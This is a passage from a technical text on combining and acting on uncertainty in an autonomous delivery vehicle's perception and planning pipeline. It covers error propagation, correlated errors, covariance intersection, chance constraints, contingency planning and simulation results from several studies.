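The last column is as much a part of the interface as the format, since otherwise each receiver's programmer will choose a different default.

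If the detector sets its own status field, it will report "normal" throughout an unsignalled failure, a risk that Shadab and Salado stress for AI components. Satellite navigation systems commonly assign this job to mechanisms that Navipedia describes as completely independent of the parts they check. Roturier and colleagues describe how the European system EGNOS uses two processing chains, one checking the other, fed by reference stations from separate manufacturers. In the delivery vehicle, a runtime monitor outside the detector should be able to change the status to "degraded" or "failed", and the detector should not be able to change it back.

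## Combining the uncertainty of several components

The delivery vehicle has to predict where a pedestrian will be three seconds from now. The simplest way is to take the person's current position and add three seconds of movement at their current speed. Both numbers come with an uncertainty estimate, but the uncertainty of the prediction also depends on whether the two errors tend to occur together.

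### The rule from metrology

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a general rule for combining uncertainties. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), issued by a joint committee of international measurement and standards bodies, calls it the law of propagation of uncertainty. For a result y that a program computes from inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the rule is

u(y)² = Σ cᵢ² u(xᵢ)² + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ rᵢⱼ u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ)

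Here u is the standard uncertainty, the standard deviation of the possible error. The sensitivity cᵢ is how much y changes per unit of change in xᵢ. The second sum runs over all pairs of inputs, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between their errors, from −1 to +1. The product rᵢⱼ u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ) is their covariance.

The vehicle's stopping distance is v·t + v²/(2a), where v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. At 10 metres a second, half a second and 5 metres a second every second, it is 15 metres. Suppose the three inputs have these uncertainties:

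| Input | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.2 m/s | 2.5 | 0.5 m |
| Delay | 0.05 s | 10 | 0.5 m |
| Deceleration | 0.5 m/s² | −2 | 1.0 m |

If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of 0.25 + 0.25 + 1, or 1.2 metres. Halving the speedometer's error would lower it by only 8 centimetres, so the team should measure the brakes first.

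Leaving out the covariance terms can cause large mistakes. Suppose the vehicle measures how far it has driven by counting wheel turns of 2 metres, each with an uncertainty of 1 centimetre. If the errors are independent, the total uncertainty after 100 turns is 10 centimetres. But if they come from not knowing the wheel's exact size, every turn is wrong by the same amount and the total uncertainty is 1 metre. JCGM advises against omitting such dependencies without justification, because doing so can lead to wrong decisions about whether something meets its specification.

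### When a straight line is not enough

The rule replaces the function with a straight line through the current estimate. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) allows this for curved functions only if they are smooth and the curvature has a negligible effect. Suppose that on a wet road the deceleration has an uncertainty of 1.5 instead of 0.5, and that the other inputs are exact. The rule gives a stopping distance of 15 metres with a standard uncertainty of 3 metres, which implies that the vehicle needs more than 21 metres in about 2.3 per cent of cases. It actually needs more than 30 metres in about 2.3 per cent of cases, because the deceleration is below 2 that often.

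Besides curvature, AI components introduce sudden jumps in how the system responds. If the detector's answer changes from "post" to "person", the planner's chosen speed drops abruptly, so there is no slope at that point to put into the formula.

The alternative is Monte Carlo sampling, in which a program draws a value for every input from its distribution, computes the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The sorted results give an interval directly, however lopsided their distribution is. Sampling is slow for rare events, since 10,000 draws contain on average only one event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. JCGM describes comparing the linear rule with Monte Carlo in advance and using the linear rule if the two agree closely enough, which suits a vehicle with limited computing time.

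*A New Method for the Nonlinear Transformation of Means and Covariances* (Julier, Uhlmann and Durrant-Whyte, 2000) proposes a compromise, which is to pass a few carefully chosen values through the function instead of thousands of random ones. For the wet road, these can be decelerations of 2.4, 5 and 7.6, with weights of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The braking distance (without the delay) then averages 11.2 metres with a standard deviation of 4.5 metres, compared with 10 and 3 metres under the linear rule.

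Sampling still requires someone to know how the inputs depend on each other, because the program must draw dependent inputs from their joint distribution. Engineers often study errors one at a time instead. *System-Level Error Propagation and Tail-Risk Amplification in Reference-Based Robotic Navigation* (2026) reports that most studies of robot calibration examine each change of coordinates in isolation. A badly aligned mounting can interact with the calibration errors, so that the total error is not the sum of the individual errors.

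### A calibrated position and a calibrated speed

Baral (2026), in *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose*, worked out what happens when one module estimates an obstacle's position and another its speed. The position error has a standard deviation of 0.30 metres and the speed error one of 0.20 metres a second. Both errors are normally distributed and both modules are perfectly calibrated. If ρ is the correlation between the errors, the position predicted three seconds ahead has the variance

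0.30² + 3² × 0.20² + 2 × 3 × ρ × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.45 + 0.36ρ

A planner that assumes independence leaves out the last term. It always uses a standard deviation of 0.67 metres and an interval of 1.31 metres on either side of the estimated position, which should contain the true position 95 per cent of the time.

| Correlation | True standard deviation | Actual coverage of the "95 per cent" interval |
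|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.35 m | 99.98% |
| 0 | 0.67 m | 95% |
| +0.9 | 0.88 m | 86.5% |

No formula that uses only the two separate estimates can fix this. Such a formula receives the same inputs, 0.30 and 0.20, whether the correlation is −0.9 or +0.9, so it must return the same answer in both cases, but the correct answers are different. Baral's proof uses only this argument, and it also holds for errors that are not normally distributed.

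Ordinary design choices can create strong correlations. Suppose the delivery vehicle's tracker calculates a person's speed from the positions in two successive pictures, each with an independent error of the same size. If the tracker sends the later position with the speed, an error that places the person too far to the left also makes the speed to the left too high, and the correlation between the two errors is +0.71. If it sends the earlier position instead, the correlation is −0.71. An engineer who checked only the calibration of each number would not notice the change.

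### Collisions in a simulated crossing

Baral then simulated a robot driving 6 metres at 1 metre a second while an obstacle crossed its path. Every 0.2 seconds the robot estimated the risk of a collision from the noisy position and speed. It drove on if the risk was below 5 per cent and otherwise stopped. Each row below comes from 30,000 trials.

| Correlation | Uncertainty used | Collisions per 10,000 trials | Average time stopped |
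|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | Assumed independence | 1.7 | 2.2 s |
| −0.9 | True covariance | 164.0 | 1.3 s |
| −0.9 | Worst case | 0.0 | 2.9 s |
| 0 | Independence (true) | 25.7 | 2.4 s |
| 0 | Worst case | 2.3 | 3.0 s |
| +0.9 | Assumed independence | 39.7 | 2.5 s |
| +0.9 | True covariance | 8.7 | 3.0 s |
| +0.9 | Worst case | 7.3 | 3.0 s |

At a correlation of +0.9, assuming independence made the robot overconfident and led to 4.6 times as many collisions as using the true covariance. At −0.9, however, using the true covariance led to almost a hundred times as many collisions as assuming independence.

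The reason is that the robot stops only when it calculates a collision risk above 5 per cent. Suppose it predicts that an obstacle will be 0.9 metres away, and that they collide if they come within 0.3 metres of each other. With the true standard deviation of 0.35 metres, the risk is 4.5 per cent, so the robot drives on. With the assumed 0.67 metres, it calculates a risk of 15 per cent and stops. The accurate estimate therefore lets the robot take risks right up to the limit, which is very high for a single decision.

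Assuming independence had given the robot an unintended safety margin. A team that replaces the assumption with a measured covariance can therefore make its vehicle more dangerous, unless it also sets the risk threshold from its error budget. The covariance still matters under a stricter threshold. When Baral lowered the threshold to 1 per cent at a correlation of +0.9, there were 12.3 collisions per 10,000 trials under assumed independence and 1.7 with the true covariance.

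The study demonstrates a mechanism but does not measure the size of the effect in real vehicles. It uses only two modules, normally distributed errors and a fixed correlation. The errors are also independent from one step to the next, whereas a tracker that misjudges a pedestrian in one picture will often misjudge the same person in the next. The collision counts are small, with the rate of 8.7 per 10,000 based on 26 collisions in 30,000 trials. A second run with the same settings gave 11.7 per 10,000, and the ratio fell from 4.6 to 3.7. Baral adds that if a neural network predicts paths from a detector's output, the dependence may vary with the situation and be too complicated for a single correlation to describe.

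### Remedies for unknown dependence

The table compares ways of setting a 95 per cent interval for the position in Baral's example.

| Method | What it requires | Interval, either side |
|---|---|---|
| Assume independence | Evidence that the errors are independent | 1.31 m |
| Send the covariance | Joint measurements of both errors | 0.70 m at −0.9, 1.72 m at +0.9 |
| Send a limit on the correlation, here ±0.5 | Evidence for the limit | 1.56 m |
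| Use the worst case | Nothing more, if the combined error is normal | 1.76 m |
| Add the error probabilities | Nothing more, for any distribution | 2.02 m |
| Calibrate the final output | Recorded predictions and outcomes | About 0.70 m at −0.9, 1.72 m at +0.9 |

The covariance adds only one number to the message, but to measure it the team has to record both errors at the same moments, against a known true position and speed. In Baral's simulations, 250 pairs of errors brought the coverage to within 2 percentage points of 95 per cent in more than 92 per cent of repetitions, and 1,000 pairs did so almost every time. The same number of real pairs from one drive would be less informative, because successive errors resemble each other. If the modules come from different suppliers, there may be no joint recordings.

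In the worst case, the correlation is +1 and the standard deviations add up to 0.30 + 3 × 0.20 = 0.90 metres. In the crossing, this bound worked about as well as the true covariance when the correlation was +0.9, but at −0.9 it made the robot stop for more than twice as long as necessary.

Adding error probabilities gives a wider interval but works for distributions of any shape. If the position and speed intervals each miss the true value in at most 2.5 per cent of cases, one or both miss in at most 5 per cent. In all other cases, the future position lies within the sum of the two ranges.

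The last option is to ignore the separate estimates and calibrate the final prediction directly. The team compares predicted positions with where people were three seconds later and sets the interval from those errors, for example by conformal prediction. These errors already reflect any dependence between components. Baral recommends calibrating separately for different operating conditions and checking the calibration again when conditions change. The team also has to recalibrate whenever it updates any component, and it cannot tell from a poor result which component caused it. For the delivery vehicle, it would be reasonable to calibrate the final prediction for common conditions and use the worst-case bound for conditions with too little data.

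### Merging two estimates of the same thing

Covariance intersection deals with a related problem, where two sources estimate the same quantity and the correlation between their errors is unknown. For example, one delivery vehicle may report a pedestrian to another, which adds the sighting to its own list and sends it back. If the first vehicle treats the returned report as independent, it counts its own sighting twice, and the uncertainty of its estimate shrinks without new evidence. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists other cases, such as merging tracks from separate filters and reusing a map.

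If two estimates x₁ and x₂ have the covariances P₁ and P₂, the merged covariance P and estimate x are

P⁻¹ = ω P₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹

x = P [ ω P₁⁻¹ x₁ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹ x₂ ]

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and engineers choose it to make P small, for instance by minimising the sum of the variances. The usual formula for independent estimates is the same without the two weights. As *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) explains, the merged covariance is made wider than under independence so that the result stays consistent even when the correlation is unknown. This guarantee assumes that the original covariances are not too small.

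Suppose a camera locates a pedestrian to within 1 metre in distance and 0.2 metres sideways, and a radar to within 0.2 metres in distance and 1 metre sideways. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives an uncertainty of 0.28 metres in both directions, compared with 0.20 metres if the errors were independent. Allowing for correlated errors adds little uncertainty here because each sensor is precise in the direction where the other is imprecise. If both sensors measured only distance, each to within 1 metre, covariance intersection would still give an uncertainty of 1 metre.

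Engineers can reduce the combined uncertainty further if they know that part of each error is independent. Split covariance intersection, the subject of *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025), treats this part separately and applies the cautious weighting only to the rest. If half of each sensor's variance is independent noise, the combined uncertainty of the two distance measurements is 0.87 metres instead of 1 metre. Without such knowledge, engineers would gain little from looking for another formula, because *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (2025) identifies covariance intersection as the optimal cautious rule for this type of problem. But covariance intersection cannot combine a position with a speed, because they are different quantities.

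### Chains and backups

For outputs that are either right or wrong, the danger of assuming independence depends on how the components are combined. Suppose the delivery vehicle's detector fails in 1 per cent of cases, its tracker in 0.5 per cent and its motion predictor in 2 per cent, and any one failure spoils the result. The overall failure rate is at most the sum, 3.5 per cent, even if the failures are dependent. Assuming independence gives 3.47 per cent, so the assumption can understate the risk only slightly.

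The difference is large for backups. In the error budget, the radar and the thermal camera each missed 1 person in 100. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person 1 time in 10,000. Without knowing how the misses are related, engineers can guarantee only that both sensors miss at most 1 person in 100, which is no better than one sensor alone. Engineers should therefore focus on measuring or reducing dependence between backups. Pinto gives the example of the Boeing 777's primary flight controls, which use different processors, programming languages and compilers so that one flaw is less likely to affect all of them.

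### Five pictures of the same person

Successive pictures from one camera are also a kind of backup. Suppose the detector misses a person in 2 per cent of pictures. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing someone in five pictures in a row would be 0.02⁵, or 3.2 in a billion. If whatever hides the person in one picture hides them in all five, the probability is 2 per cent, about 6 million times higher.

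Even a small amount of dependence makes the lower figure far too low. If only a tenth of the misses come from dirt that stays on the lens for all five pictures, and the rest are independent, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.2 per cent, more than 600,000 times the independent figure.

In the traffic-sign study by Groß and colleagues, a majority vote over ten pictures was wrong in 369 cases in 10,000. If the network's errors on single pictures had been independent, the vote would have been wrong in fewer than 6.

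Taking the lowest uncertainty in the series avoids the independence assumption and would be valid if no single estimate were ever too low. Real estimates are sometimes too low, and this rule tends to pick those. The time-series wrapper calibrates the uncertainty of the vote itself. It achieved the best score with only two of its four added factors, the share of pictures that agree with the vote and the summed certainty of those pictures.

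Averaging measurements reduces uncertainty less when their errors are positively correlated. If ten distance readings each have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the standard deviation of their average is 0.16 metres if the errors are independent, but 0.30 metres if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3. With that correlation, no number of readings could bring it below 0.27 metres.

### Comparing designs before building them

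Dependence is easier to remove while a system is still being designed. *Towards Using Probabilistic Models to Design Software Systems with Inherent Uncertainty* (Serban, Poll and Visser) proposes MUDD (Modeling Uncertainty During Design), a method for comparing architectures at this stage. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence others, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Each AI component has a variable for whether its uncertainty is low or high, and arrows point to that variable from the component's epistemic and aleatoric sources of uncertainty.

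They compared two designs for a driving system that detects objects, estimates depth and labels every pixel of a camera image. The three tasks share one base network in the end-to-end design, while each has its own in the component-based design. To fill in the tables, they trained both designs on street scenes and counted how often each kind of uncertainty was high. The threshold for "high" was the lowest uncertainty of any wrongly classified test example, so many correct answers also counted as highly uncertain.

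For object detection in the component-based design, epistemic uncertainty is high in 14 per cent of cases and aleatoric uncertainty in 16 per cent. The detector's output is highly uncertain in 41 per cent of cases if only the epistemic source is high, in 57 per cent if only the aleatoric source is, and always if both are. Together this gives

0.14 × 0.84 × 0.41 + 0.86 × 0.16 × 0.57 + 0.14 × 0.16 × 1 = 0.149

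The network passes such figures on until they reach the planner. When depth estimation had high aleatoric uncertainty, planning was about 10 per cent less likely to be uncertain in the component-based design than in the end-to-end design. Serban and colleagues then varied how strongly this source of uncertainty affected the depth estimate. Above a probability of about 0.7, the end-to-end design was better. They suggest the component-based design for places with few surprises, such as a warehouse. In slides on the method, they added a lidar as a second source of depth and a voter to combine the two, and the comparison changed again.

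These results depend heavily on the numbers in the tables. In the component-based design, each uncertain input raises the probability of uncertain planning by about a third, which looks like an assumption rather than a measurement. The model also treats the three components' sources of uncertainty as independent, although all three components use the same camera picture, so low sun could affect them all. An engineer can correct this by adding a variable for low sun with arrows to all three.

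Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, as Serban and colleagues acknowledge, so their model leaves out the effect of braking on the next picture. *Evaluating Architectural Safeguards for Uncertain AI Black-Box Components* (Scheerer, 2023) comes closer to capturing this effect by modelling how a system and its surroundings change over time. The method extends Palladio, a tool for predicting the reliability of software from its architecture. Engineers add a sensitivity model, which describes how the AI component's chance of error depends on factors such as brightness and contrast. They can then compare safeguards before building them, such as a filter that processes the input first or several models that vote.

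Scheerer tested the reliability predictions on networks that steer a car and found them plausible. For two systems without AI components, a sensor network and a load balancer, the framework for adaptive systems gave the same results as specialised simulators. Neither test compared predicted failure rates with failures on the road. The predictions can also only be as good as the sensitivity model. If engineers leave out a factor that affects several voting models at once, the vote will look safer than it is.

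## Acting on uncertainty in planning and control

Suppose the delivery vehicle's planner receives a shape at the kerb 30 metres ahead. It has a 35 per cent chance of being a pedestrian, and its stated position could be off by half a metre. The planner can use these numbers in five ways:

- It can brake if the probability of a pedestrian is above a threshold.
- It can leave a larger safety margin when the position is less certain.
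- It can accept only paths whose calculated chance of a collision stays below a limit.
- It can choose a speed that lets the vehicle either stop or drive on once the shape's behaviour becomes clear.
- It can look for more information, for example by slowing down or moving sideways for a better view.

A threshold is the simplest method, and its value should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. If hitting a person counts as 1,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, braking is better whenever the chance of a collision exceeds about 1 in 1,000. A threshold this low requires good calibration at very small probabilities, where errors are rare and data are scarce. A threshold also produces the same response at a probability of 35 per cent as at 95 per cent, whereas the other four methods allow responses between full braking and none.

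### A limit on the chance of collision

A chance constraint requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability. Suppose a pedestrian stands beside the vehicle's path. The vehicle extends 1 metre from its centre line and the pedestrian 0.3 metres from theirs, so they touch if the true sideways distance between the two is less than D = 1.3 metres. If d is the estimated distance and its error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

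P(collision) = P(true distance < D) = Φ( (D − d) / σ )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below x. Limiting this probability to ε and solving for d gives

d ≥ D + Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) · σ

For a limit of 1 per cent, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. For 1 in 10,000 it is 3.72.

| Standard deviation σ | Distance needed at 1% risk | Distance needed at 0.01% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.3 m | 1.3 m |
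| 0.2 m | 1.8 m | 2.0 m |
| 0.5 m | 2.5 m | 3.2 m |
| 1 m | 3.6 m | 5.0 m |

The margin beyond D doubles when the standard deviation σ doubles. Making the limit 100 times stricter widens the margin by only 60 per cent, but this figure depends on the normal distribution accurately describing very rare errors. The standard deviation must also include the uncertainty in the vehicle's estimate of its own position.

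The limit on collision risk has to come from the error budget. A vehicle that passed 10 pedestrians an hour and took a 1 per cent risk of hitting each would hit someone every ten hours on average. In practice the risk tends to be lower, because the vehicle replans several times a second and its estimates improve as it gets closer. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) cites several studies in which collisions were much rarer than the limit allowed. The size of that margin is not guaranteed, so a team has to measure it. Many planners also apply the limit to each moment separately, so a 1 per cent limit over 20 moments can allow a total risk of 20 per cent.

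### Keeping several futures open

When a child at the kerb will either wait or run into the road, the planner can use contingency planning, since a margin does not suit this situation. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this approach. The plan starts with a shared trunk, which the vehicle follows whatever the child does. It splits into one branch for each outcome at the branching time, when the planner expects to know what the child is doing.

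Suppose the child is 22 metres ahead and her intention will be clear in one second. If the vehicle keeps driving at 10 metres per second, she will be 12 metres away by then, and it will need 15 metres to stop. If it slows gently, at 2 metres per second squared, she will be 13 metres away and it will need 10.4 metres. It can then still stop in time if she runs, and it loses very little time if she waits.

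The plan depends on the right branching time. If her intention takes two seconds to become clear and the vehicle continues to slow gently, it will be 6 metres from her but need 6.6 metres to stop. A later branching time therefore requires harder braking from the start. A single branching time may be too crude when there are several road users. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) allows several branching times, so the plan can split again as each person's intention becomes clear.

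Probabilities can help the planner weigh the branches, but Zheng and colleagues argue that it must keep a response ready for every outcome it models until the uncertainty is resolved. In one illustration, they treat an outcome as settled once its probability exceeds 95 per cent. Even with perfect calibration, a planner that acted right at 95 per cent would be wrong about 1 time in 20, which is far too often when children are standing at the kerb.

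The choice of plan also depends on how the planner combines the possible futures. *CoPlanner* (2025) generates several futures and averages the cost of a plan over them with equal weights. Unless collisions carry a very high cost, the average can favour a plan that is comfortable in nine futures but hits a child in the tenth. Changing the weights does not help with a future that nobody modelled. Zheng and colleagues call contingencies "known unknowns", because designers know what form they take but not when they will occur.

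### Two predictors with the same planner

Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, tested how much a planner gains from better predictions. They trained two nearly identical motion predictors, Trajectron++ and HAICU, on driving data that include class probabilities, such as 0.6 for a pedestrian and 0.3 for a cyclist. Both predictors output several possible paths for each road user, with probabilities and covariances, but only HAICU can take the class probabilities as input.

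They then connected each predictor to the same planner and ran it on nuPlan, a driving benchmark, in closed loop, so that the vehicle's actions affected what happened next. The planner draws an ellipse around each predicted position that contains the true position with a chosen probability. It enlarges the ellipse by the dimensions of both vehicles and stays outside it. For a probability of 99 per cent, the ellipse extends 3.03 standard deviations, compared with 2.33 in the formula above, which makes it more cautious. The plans for different futures share only their first step, so the trunk is very short.

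The baseline predictor assumes everyone keeps their current velocity and uses a fixed standard deviation of 0.14 metres. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop score, 3-second horizon | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.70 ± 0.04 |
| Closed-loop score, 8-second horizon | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |
| Progress compared with an expert, 8 s | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
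| Time to collision, 8 s | 1.19 s | 2.52 s | 1.69 s |
| Average position error, best of five samples, 8 s | 4.71 m | 5.70 m | 3.87 m |
| Negative log-likelihood, 8 s | 3.29 | 1.95 | 1,720 |
| Calibration error, 8 s | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Negative log-likelihood is high when a predictor gives little probability to what actually happens, so lower is better.

Over 8 seconds, HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ is more than three times its standard error, assuming the two results are independent. Its lead over constant velocity is only slightly more than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

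However, nuPlan doesn't supply class probabilities, so HAICU ran without its distinguishing input. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of better predicted distributions than for the value of passing on uncertainty about an object's class while driving. Both predictors had a calibration error of 0.13 over 8 seconds, but HAICU's distributions were narrower and gave more probability to what happened.

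Shah and colleagues conclude that for this kind of planner, the quality of the whole predicted distribution matters more than the accuracy of the best guesses. In support of this, the planner drove better with HAICU than with Trajectron++, even though HAICU had larger position errors. The constant-velocity baseline is evidence against it, since it had by far the worst log-likelihood and still came second.

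They also multiplied the predicted covariances by factors from one quarter to five before passing them to the planner. With HAICU, a factor of one third gave the best score, 0.77 ± 0.04, compared with 0.73 ± 0.03 without scaling. The difference is smaller than its standard error, so it is weak evidence that HAICU's predictions were too cautious. At factors of three and above, the score fell to between 0.64 and 0.66.

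A factor of one third shrinks every standard deviation by 42 per cent. Compared with no scaling, progress rose from 0.60 to 0.68, but the time to collision fell from 3.19 to 2.35 seconds. A team that chose the factor by the overall score would accept smaller safety margins in exchange for faster driving. With Trajectron++, no factor raised the score above 0.58. Scaling changes the width of a distribution but cannot add a right turn that is missing from the prediction.

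### Passing on every uncertainty

Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, tested a system that does pass its doubts on while driving. It carries three kinds of uncertainty from one component to the next as a vehicle crosses a junction:

1. A filter tracks the other vehicle and gives probabilities for its intent: straight on, left or right.
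2. A forecaster predicts a path for each intent, with a covariance at every step.
3. A collision detector adds the covariance of the vehicle's own position and computes a collision probability for each intent, using the same normal-distribution formula as above.
4. If the probability for the most likely intent exceeds 1 per cent, a decision module removes the other vehicle's predicted path from the area where its own vehicle may drive.
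5. The planner finds a path within the remaining rectangle, and a safety filter keeps the vehicle inside it.

The researchers compared this pipeline with a planner that ignores uncertainty and one that uses the chance constraint directly. Each drove 100 simulated crossings with one other vehicle.

| Planner | Collisions | Reached the exit safely | Average time, successful trials | Planning cycles without a solution |
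|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 0% | 100% | 11.9 s | 0% |
| Ignores uncertainty | 36% | 64% | 7.7 s | 0% |
| Chance constraint | 10% | 58% | 11.9 s | 14.2% |

The chance-constrained planner received the same intent estimates and forecasts as the full pipeline. The clearance it required was sometimes wider than the lane, so no path satisfied the constraint. The planner then repeated its last workable command, which caused collisions. In another 32 trials it neither collided nor reached the exit. The planner therefore needed a safe response for when uncertainty left no acceptable path, as well as the uncertainty estimates themselves.

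The researchers then removed one kind of information at a time. Collisions rose to 29 per cent without intent estimation, 9 per cent without the forecaster and 5 per cent without localisation uncertainty. The 29 per cent figure overstates the value of passing on uncertainty about intent, because the researchers replaced the estimate with a random intent stated as certain, which was wrong two times out of three. The 5 per cent figure rests on five collisions, and the full pipeline's zero collisions in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to 4.5 per cent, by the same calculation as for an error-free leaf of the uncertainty wrapper.

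Step 4 can also completely ignore an unlikely but dangerous intent, because it uses only the most likely one. Xu and colleagues chose this rule because a weighted average can understate the risk from such an intent. But if a child has a 70 per cent chance of waiting and a 30 per cent chance of running in front of the vehicle, the system uses only the harmless intent. They reply that the position covariance grows when intents are about equally likely, which makes the system more cautious. That helps less at 70 to 30 than at 50 to 50, and a contingency plan would deal with the running child directly.

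The pipeline also avoided collisions in four runs with small robots, where a motion-capture system supplied the positions. In one run, the other robot zigzagged in a pattern that matched none of the three intents. The intent probabilities fluctuated, the permitted area stayed small, and the robot using the pipeline waited until the way was clear. It took 15.3 seconds to cross, compared with 7.5 to 13.2 seconds in the other runs.

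### Doubt that would change the plan

A planner can leave an uncertainty unresolved if resolving it would not change the plan. For example, if a vehicle cannot tell whether a shape behind a fence is a post or a person, it may take the same path either way. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SIGMA, a system that asks for more information only when an answer would probably improve the plan. SIGMA queries a large vision-language model in a data centre, which recognises more kinds of object than the vehicle's own detector but takes longer to respond.

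SIGMA first plans with a cautious picture of the scene, in which it enlarges obstacles to allow for position errors. It then draws plausible positions for the obstacles, plans again for each, and averages the relative saving:

expected planning gain = average of [ (cost of cautious plan − cost of plan for this sample) / cost of cautious plan ]

Suppose a cardboard box lies near the edge of the delivery vehicle's lane, and a path round it has a planning cost of 10. In half the samples of the box's position, the box is clear of the lane and the cost falls to 6. In the other half it stays at 10. The average cost is therefore 8, an expected gain of 20 per cent. If the box is on the far pavement with the same position error, every sample gives the same plan and the gain is zero. SIGMA sends a query only if the gain outweighs the cost of the query and the delay, and if the answer is expected before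 the vehicle reaches the obstacle. The vehicle's own planner stays in control throughout.

Chen and colleagues tested SIGMA in a driving simulator against a vehicle that made no queries and one that made them at fixed intervals.

| Scene | No queries | Fixed intervals | SIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four unknown objects, 6 m/s | 25.9 s | 24.1 s | 22.4 s |
| No unknown objects, 3 m/s | 42.5 s | 42.3 s | 43.0 s |
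| One unknown object, 3 m/s | 48.1 s | 44.0 s | 44.9 s |
| Two unknown objects, 3 m/s | 55.4 s | 47.6 s | 45.4 s |
| Junction with a moving unknown vehicle | Failed | 23.4 s | 17.3 s |

In the first scene, SIGMA made two queries instead of four. In the slower scenes, its success rate was more than 6 per cent higher than the next-best method's. It was not always the fastest. It gained most where the timing of a query could change the route, as at the junction, where a query let the vehicle overtake the unknown vehicle instead of following it to the end.

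These results mainly show a way to avoid unnecessary caution. SIGMA starts from a plan that already avoids every object the detector has found, and calculates how much better the vehicle could do with more knowledge. It cannot calculate a gain for a pedestrian the detector has missed. The vehicle's own detector also has to flag an object as possibly unknown, and it did so for only 61 per cent of the unknown objects in the test pictures. The delivery vehicle could use expected planning gain to help decide when to ask for help, but should not rely on it to decide when to be careful.

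### Vehicles that freeze

A common objection to acting on uncertainty is that a cautious vehicle will hardly move. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) calls this the freezing robot problem, in which a robot in a crowd stops or moves far too cautiously because most nearby actions look risky.

For example, suppose a pedestrian stands at the kerb and the delivery vehicle's centre line can be at most 2.5 metres away without the vehicle crossing into oncoming traffic. At a 1 per cent limit, the margin formula allows the vehicle to pass only if the standard deviation is at most 0.52 metres. If the standard deviation is 1 metre at dusk, the vehicle has no permitted path and waits until the pedestrian leaves.

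Serfling and colleagues measured the effect with a simulated robot in a corridor full of walking people. They made the stated uncertainty of the pedestrian predictions and of the robot's own position too small or too large. The table gives results for the most crowded scene, with travel times from successful runs only.

| Prediction uncertainty | Position uncertainty | Runs that reached the goal | Travel time | Average predicted collision risk |
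|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Default | 78.0% | 48.2 s | – |
| Too small | Too small | 87.7% | 47.3 s | 0.09% |
| Too small | Too large | 47.3% | 46.7 s | 0.04% |
| Too large | Too small | 95.4% | 56.9 s | 1.59% |
| Too large | Too large | 67.3% | 47.1 s | 0.76% |

When only the prediction uncertainty was too large, the robot was slow but reached its goal most often. When both were too large, it drove faster and failed more often. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution, in which too much uncertainty lowers the calculated collision risk. Suppose the best guess is that a pedestrian will be exactly in the delivery vehicle's path, and a collision means being within 1.3 metres in both directions. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in each direction, the calculated risk is 98 per cent. With 5 metres it is 4 per cent, and with 12 metres it is 0.7 per cent, which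 is below the 1 per cent limit, so the vehicle would drive on.

The margin formula avoids this flaw because it counts every position on the wrong side of the boundary as a collision. For a pedestrian beside the path, the calculated risk therefore rises towards 50 per cent as the uncertainty grows. The drawback is that the required margin also keeps growing.

Dilution may not explain all the results in the table. Success also fell, from 87.7 to 47.3 per cent, when the position uncertainty was too large and the prediction uncertainty too small. The researchers changed the position uncertainty through the noise settings of the localisation filter, which may have made the filter less accurate. In all four altered settings, the robot was within collision distance of someone for at least 4 per cent of the time, far more than it predicted, so none of the four was well calibrated.

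As the objection says, a vehicle cannot simply inflate every uncertainty to be safe, and Deglurkar and colleagues' driving tests and Baral's crossing also showed the drawbacks of too much caution. But the risk of freezing does not justify ignoring uncertainty. In the same crowded corridor, Serfling and colleagues' planner with default settings reached its goal in 78 per cent of runs, compared with 50 per cent for a similar planner that ignored uncertainty about the robot's own position. It was also slightly faster.

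Several measures reduce freezing without hiding the uncertainty. With more accurate estimates, the vehicle needs smaller margins. It can also slow down instead of keeping further away. At 3 metres a second the delivery vehicle stops within 2.4 metres, so it can pass closer to someone who might step out, provided the team sets a separate rule for low speeds. The survey describes methods that predict where a robot is likely to get stuck, so that it can avoid those places. Other methods reward the robot for more assertive movement during training, but a vehicle near pedestrians would still need a firm limit on collision risk.

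### Designs without explicit interfaces

All these methods assume that components pass each other explicit estimates. An end-to-end system instead uses one neural network to turn sensor data into a path or steering commands. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, on why Tesla replaced its modular design. The old design was easier to debug, he said, but "codifying human values was really difficult". For example, how early and how hard to brake depends on the situation in ways that are difficult to write as rules.

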